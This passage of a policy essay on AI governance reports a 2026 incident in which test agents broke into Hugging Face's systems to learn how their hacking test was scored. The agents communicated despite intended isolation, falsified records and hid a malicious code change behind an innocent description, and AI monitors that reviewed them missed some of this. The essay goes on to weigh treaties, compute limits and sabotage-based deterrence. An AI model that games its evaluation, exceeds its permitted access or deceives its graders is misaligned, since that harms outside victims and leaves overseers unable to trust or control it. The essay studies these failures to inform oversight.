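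A government would also have to work out what was happening before choosing any of these. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to diagnose the situation and recommend a response to the president. Nine months later, AI agents carried out a much smaller but real attack on two companies, and at first neither company knew who was behind it.

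### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers, happened while OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with most of their usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI's technical report, published that August, gives most of this timeline:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | After an alert, OpenAI's staff trace odd activity to a hacking test but let the test continue |
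| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI finds that agents have compromised an internal service and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | A further alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and begins containment |
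| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version that it had missed |

OpenAI invited researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which later recovered records of about 17,600 of the attackers' actions and said they had been inside its systems for roughly two and a half days.

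Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in to its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used a language model to sort through its security alerts, and connections between those alerts exposed the attack. AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. This is good evidence that AI can help defenders keep up with an automated attack, but Hugging Face could not tell which model had attacked it or who was running the model.

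OpenAI identified its own agents a week after the attack ended, partly by luck. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, after investigating the separate alert in its own systems, it found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. The two companies then compared their records and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

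OpenAI could have acted much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws. OpenAI acknowledges that its incident-response leaders did not understand the significance of the agents' communication when they dealt with the problem in early July. On 27 June, the alert worked but staff decided they did not need to stop the test, so a better detector would not have helped.

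The defenders were only partly responsible for ending the attack. Hugging Face removed the agents' access and rebuilt the affected machines, but METR found that activity had already begun to fall on 12 July, when many agents' runs ended. METR does not know why so many ended then.

### What a deliberate defector would do differently

The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. They did not set out to damage the company, which found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models or data sets it hosts. Someone who wanted to do harm might have used the same access to sabotage software that thousands of developers rely on.

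A deliberate attacker would also be harder to identify. OpenAI helped to solve the case by searching its own records and telling the victim what it found, which a hostile government or criminal group would not do. The agents made some effort to hide what they were doing, and METR found falsified records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. But these attempts were small-scale, and OpenAI saw little evidence that the agents had tried to deceive human reviewers rather than the automated system they thought would grade them.

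Containing a hostile operator's agents would be harder still. OpenAI could stop the tests, lock away the model and search for remaining copies, and it still needed nine days to find the last one. Hugging Face could only repair its own systems, so if the operator had been hostile, the same agents could have returned the next day through a different flaw or moved on to another company.

The incident may exaggerate the danger in one respect. The main attacker was an unreleased research model from one of the world's best-resourced laboratories, and METR says that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in its tests. Few criminals could do that in 2026. OpenAI nevertheless expects attackers to build groups of agents and use them in more sophisticated attacks than this one. The company has an interest in presenting its failure as a problem for everybody, but the forecast is plausible because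 open-weight models are only a short time behind the leading models in cyber skills.

OpenAI also found that, in some tests, its agents were more than a hundred times less likely to attack outside systems when it restored the instructions and software it uses for ordinary customers. This suggests that compliant developers can prevent many accidents of this kind without formal proof, but it doesn't apply to defectors, who would leave such safeguards off.

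The investigation showed that AI can be unreliable at monitoring other AI. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR had them analysed by agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The analysts made mistakes that METR did not notice for some time, and they often accepted the attackers' view of their own actions. In one case, an attacker had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description, and the analyst's account did not make the deception clear. METR found no sign that its analysts had lied, but could not rule it out.

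Under a verified-only regime, developers could prove that an AI monitor reads every record, or that it cannot alter the logs. Proving that it would recognise deception is much harder, because that would require a formal definition of deception.

### Freedoms that defenders need

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work. The analysis required submitting real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own computers, so no stolen credentials left its systems either.

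If a verified-only regime had covered GLM-5.2, Hugging Face would have had to break the rules to investigate the attack. Vectra AI's *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI afterwards gave Hugging Face access to models with weaker safety filters for defensive work. A regime could license defenders in the same way, but it would need to do so before an attack and include small organisations, since an attacker can choose a target without a licence.

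The freedom a defensive AI needs depends on its job. A system that reads a company's logs and reports the probability of an attack can do little direct harm, so its specification can be simple. A system that disconnects infected machines from its owner's network needs more careful limits. For example, it must never cut off life-support equipment, and staff must be able to reverse anything it does. Engineers could plausibly prove that the system obeys both of these limits.

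No verifier could approve pursuing an attacker into someone else's network, because the defenders have no reliable world model of that network. Suppose the defensive AI traces an attack to a server in another country. Disabling that server might stop the attack, but the server might belong to a hospital whose systems the attackers have hijacked. RAND's option of releasing AI tools against a rogue system has the same problem on a global scale, because the tools would have to operate on vast numbers of computers that their makers had never examined.

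Compliant AI could therefore warn of an attack anywhere, but act automatically only on systems that their owners had modelled in advance. Elsewhere, people would have to authorise each response, and the attack would continue while they decided. This delay lowers k, the rate at which compliant actors can remove defectors' resources in the growth model.

Delays in detection matter more as attacks speed up. If defenders had a 3 per cent chance of noticing an intrusion in any given hour, they would have an 84 per cent chance of noticing one that lasted 60 hours, about as long as the agents spent inside Hugging Face, but only a 17 per cent chance of noticing one that lasted six. To restore the original odds, they would have to detect intrusions about ten times as quickly.

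Attackers also choose when and where to strike. The Hugging Face intrusion happened mostly over a weekend, and the company has since changed its system so that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day. The company can watch its own network that closely, but a society has to watch every hospital, laboratory and power station. Defectors can target whichever one responds most slowly, and can practise on a copy of its software first.

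Wei Dai made a point in 2019 that applies to these limits. He wrote that if a majority cannot match whatever unaligned AI does, it would make more sense to seek a large enough advantage to prevent such AI from arising, or to get the world's governments to prevent it together.

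## What universal compliance would require

Wei Dai's alternative was to prevent unrestricted AI from arising at all. People who favour this need only show that defences would fail once against something from which nobody could recover. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this case and includes the full text of a treaty for governments to adapt. It starts from the warning by Yudkowsky and Soares, who leads the institute, but argues that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable.

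Scher and colleagues concede that humanity could probably survive terrorists' misuse of AI, even if it caused unprecedented catastrophes. They worry more about a system that its developers cannot control. They also doubt that defence would be enough. Some weapons, perhaps biological ones, may be cheap to use and infeasible to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may get the AI before defenders finish hardening the targets. They think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too difficult to stop.

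If twenty new technologies each had an independent 10 per cent chance of being that dangerous, there would be an 88 per cent chance that at least one was. Scher and colleagues give no such figures. A weapon does harm only if a defector obtains and uses it, though an uncontrolled superintelligence could do both itself.

Partial compliance would only delay unrestricted AI. By one estimate, if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

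### The draft agreement

The draft limits the computation used in training, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The limits are:

- Up to 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers must submit their code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, which may use only techniques on an agreed list.
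- Above 10^24, training is forbidden.
- Further training of models that already exist is forbidden above 10^23.

The ban would start at less training compute than developers have already used. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit to leave a margin for better algorithms.

To enforce these limits, inspectors would have to know where the chips are. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. Inspectors could watch the facilities in person and by camera, measure their power use, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner described it honestly. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

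Members would also track new chips from the factory onwards. This looks feasible because few companies can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of one of the machines needed to produce them.

The draft would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train. Officials would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers, so governments could plausibly keep track of most of them. A few people trying out a different kind of AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

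A state that refused to join could not buy AI chips, or the equipment to make them, from members. If there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and freeze its assets. As a last resort, they could sabotage its systems, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters, and would face the same treatment if it resumed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would be difficult in practice. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

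The two leading members, the United States and China, would be especially hard to police. They would be the only initial members of the executive council, which must unanimously approve any surprise inspection, so each could apparently veto inspections of its own territory. To compensate, the draft lets both countries use their own intelligence services and allows members to take protective action without waiting for the council's approval. Enforcement against either country would therefore depend largely on espionage and the threat of force.

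### How complete enforcement must be

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at a realistic but optimistic speed, would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The table below shows how long larger clusters would take at the same speed per chip. The last column shows how easily Scher and colleagues think governments could find a cluster of each size.

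| H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Challenging |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Becoming difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |

A cluster of 1,000 chips might escape notice, and it could pass the draft's limit in less than two weeks. But a run a hundred times larger would take it three years, and in that time an employee might talk or a rival's spies might find it. Inspectors therefore need to find every cluster that could finish a dangerous run before someone exposes it, but not every chip. This task is manageable only while dangerous training takes a lot of computation.

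Universal compliance also depends on how many people could try to break the rules. Suppose inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of stopping each attempt. If only five actors can afford a dangerous training run and all five try, the chance of stopping them all is 77 per cent. If a thousand people try to run a copied model, about fifty will succeed.

### Copied models

Running a copied model takes far less hardware than training one, and the draft would leave much of that hardware unmonitored. Nobody would have to declare a cluster of sixteen H100s, which has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model of about 1,000 gigabytes.

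Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can feasibly stop people from using models whose weights are already public, but they hope to prevent large modifications. However, 16 H100s would reach the draft's limit for further training in about ten weeks, so the owner of a small, legal cluster could exceed it unobserved. Removing a model's refusals usually takes much less computation than the limit.

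They tolerated this gap in August 2025 because it was not obvious that merely running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. They also warned that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, if AI kept improving before governments reached an agreement. A year later, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and the open-weight GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software. A treaty signed at the end of 2026 would therefore leave more dangerous models in circulation than the authors had in mind.

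A ban on large training runs would still help defenders against the models attackers already have. It would hold the attackers' AI at roughly its present level, although better prompts and tools might slowly improve it. Without a ban, their AI would improve every few months. If hardening had cut an attack's chance of success to 1 per cent, a ban would make it more likely to stay there.

### If verified systems were allowed

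The draft agreement calls for a halt, while a verified-only regime would allow powerful AI to run if it had a guarantee. Inspectors would therefore have to check different things under a verified-only regime.

Under a halt, inspectors mainly need to know whether chips are training a large model. With current methods, chips exchange much more data in training than in running a finished model, so slow cables between them would prevent training but still allow finished models to run. Slow cables would therefore not help enforce a ban on running a model without its verifier. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI than that nobody is using an existing one dangerously, and they expect controls on running models to be more invasive.

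A verified-only regime would also give other countries less warning of a violation than a halt on training would. Since the verifier checks only what an AI proposes, members could legally train very large models and keep them in their data centres. To break the agreement, a state might only have to disconnect the verifier, whereas a state that broke a halt might need four months to train a dangerous model on 10,000 H100s.

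Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that cannot run uncertified programs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop controls on AI chips that are secure against states that would cheat only if they expected to get away with it. Adding the controls to existing chips might take another one or two years, or about four if the chips had to be replaced. The whole process would therefore take roughly three to nine years, and governments would have to rely on inspectors until then.

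On the other hand, states would have more reason to join a verified-only regime than a halt, because members could use powerful AI for medicine, energy and industry. Governments might begin with a halt and permit verified systems later. The draft already allows exceptions for activities such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above the training limit, if the coalition supervises them. Ammann has narrow fields like these in mind for guaranteed-safe AI, so they would be a sensible place to start.

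### Enforcement without consent

If a government learns that a rival will soon deploy unrestricted AI, it can accept this, negotiate or try to prevent it. The United States accepted the Soviet Union's atomic bomb without going to war. Governments have tried both negotiation and prevention with Iran's nuclear programme, including sanctions, a deal in 2015, the Stuxnet computer worm and, in June 2025, Israeli and American air strikes.

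Acceptance is easier for a country with good defences. Negotiation is hard because the parties have to agree on what the AI will be used for as well as on whether it is safe. Most states would oppose deploying AI that might escape control, but they might be just as afraid of a rival's perfectly controlled military AI, and a safety certificate would not remove that fear.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. It is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to use AI to dominate the others, or risked losing control of its AI, its rivals would disable the project. They might begin by spying and secretly sabotaging training runs, then use computer viruses to attack data centres' cooling or power systems. If that failed, they could use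 missiles.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default, because large data centres are so hard to protect. Burying one could make construction take three to five times as long, and spies or hackers might still get in. They reject a voluntary moratorium, arguing that armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and that each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

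This objection is strong against a voluntary pause but weaker against Scher and colleagues' draft, which provides for inspections and force. Both plans ultimately rely on the threat of sabotage. Under the draft, members would agree in advance on what justified an attack and promise not to treat a proportionate one as aggression. A state outside the treaty would not have made that promise and might retaliate.

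Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that deterrence of this kind is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it. Their historical examples include Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. These attacks had mixed results, since North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

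*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Verified software makes this more likely, because defectors can use it too, and it would make their data centres harder to sabotage quietly. If the world became good at verified security, it might therefore have to choose between bombing a defector and accepting its AI.

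Another danger is that governments could mistake an AI project for a bid for dominance. Suppose they watch twenty large projects, and each has a 5 per cent chance a year of being misread this way. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 64 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, clear warnings about what would provoke each response, and data centres far from cities. They also suggest AI inspectors that would report only whether a project complied, so that a state would not have to reveal its secrets.

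Sabotage cannot undo the release of a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Against terrorists, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on tracking chips, protecting unreleased models from theft, and making AI services refuse dangerous requests. Once a model is in circulation, these measures can limit the hardware available to run it, but they cannot remove the copies.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

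Enforcement would become more intrusive if training AI came to require less computing power. If the requirement fell threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 H100s to less than one within three years. Monitoring would eventually have to cover ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could do this and think it would be wrong, which is one of their reasons for restricting research instead.

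They accept that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and centralise chips, but reply that an uncontrolled race is worse because between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. They propose shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards.

This reply works better for a halt, under which nobody would have the most powerful AI, than for a verified-only regime. Some people would still have it under that regime, and whoever wrote the specifications would decide what it could do. The draft also concentrates power in the executive council, which could amend the treaty by itself, while other members could only make recommendations.

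A government that controlled the specification for messaging software could define criticism of itself as a harm. Chips that ran only compliant software would then enforce censorship more thoroughly than any police force could, and the proofs that the software met its specification would all be valid.

Even an honest verifier could be wrong. If every country relied on the same one, a single flaw might let dangerous systems through everywhere. Suppose instead that three countries each built their own, and a system needed approval from all three. If each verifier independently approved 1 per cent of dangerous systems, only one in a million would pass all three. The benefit would be much smaller if all three used the same flawed world model. Requiring three approvals would also block more safe systems. If each verifier independently rejected 5 per cent of them, about 14 per cent would fail at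 least one check.

Off-switches have a similar weakness. The draft would allow the executive council to disable chips remotely if inspectors could not confirm that the chips' owners were complying. Anyone who hijacked that mechanism could shut down the AI that hospitals and network defenders depend on.

Omohundro has briefly considered these dangers. The Future of Life Institute's podcast *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (2023) spends two and a half minutes of its roughly two hours on the risks of totalitarianism. In the comments on Goldhaber and Omohundro's 2024 post, he imagined a world in which secure infrastructure sets absolute limits on total computing power, on what AI can do by itself and on harmful economic competition. People would be completely free as long as they did not harm each other or the infrastructure.

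Someone would have to decide what counts as harming the infrastructure. A strike by data-centre engineers might qualify, and so might publishing a flaw in the verifier. Omohundro suggests precisely defining, in mathematical terms, voting systems and other ways of making collective decisions, so that people could be sure the infrastructure followed them. This would protect against fraud, but not against a majority that voted for oppressive rules, or against a small group that wrote the rules before anyone else could vote.

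### Does a pause have to be stable?

Goldhaber and Omohundro dismiss a pause as unstable, since rivals could continue developing AI. A commenter with experience in cryptography doubted that provable safety was an alternative. He pointed out that proving a voting system correct would do nothing to stop AI-designed bioweapons.

Omohundro said that a pause would be great if it were possible, and that he had signed the 2023 open letter calling for one. He thought the letter had started a useful discussion but had not slowed anything down. He expected a pause to be unstable and to provide a little extra time at best, which would have lasting value only if people used it to develop provable safety.

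The two sides are therefore closer than they appear. A pause that is certain to end can still be worth having if defenders make faster progress than defectors while it lasts. One commenter on the 2024 post expected that replacing the world's insecure infrastructure would take at least five to ten years. If it takes that long, the six months that Scher and colleagues expect from an American pause would cover 5 to 10 per cent of the work. Two years of restraint by both America and China would cover 20 to 40 per cent, which might be enough to protect the most dangerous targets.

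A short pause could also lose some of the time it gained if companies kept buying chips throughout, because they could then train much larger models as soon as it ended. The draft agreement would let the executive council limit chip production partly to prevent this stockpiling. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year halt might substantially reduce the risk, but they want governments to be ready for one lasting decades, because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe.

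### Where governments stand

No government has proposed anything close to the draft agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, an Associated Press report, describes it as a form of self-regulation. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it lacks the kind of regulator that Askell and colleagues thought might explain why the American nuclear industry succeeded at policing itself.

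Four days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The United States calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not mean the talks are about systems smarter than people. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the two presidents agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government's statement refers to an AI dialogue.

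In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted to prevent misunderstandings, and warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

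Trump has ruled out binding international limits for now. At the summit in Shenzhen he was enthusiastic about AI but said that "we have to watch it". He has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Some American politicians disagree. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang on the risk of losing control of superintelligence. Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, is now Meta's chief AI officer.

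The incident channel could still be useful. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company did not know for days who was responsible. If something similar happened between countries, a quick admission that it was an accident might prevent retaliation. Scher and colleagues list such hotlines among the preparations governments could make immediately. Shared testing methods would also bring a verified-only regime slightly closer, since two governments cannot accept each other's certificates until they agree on what a certificate must show.
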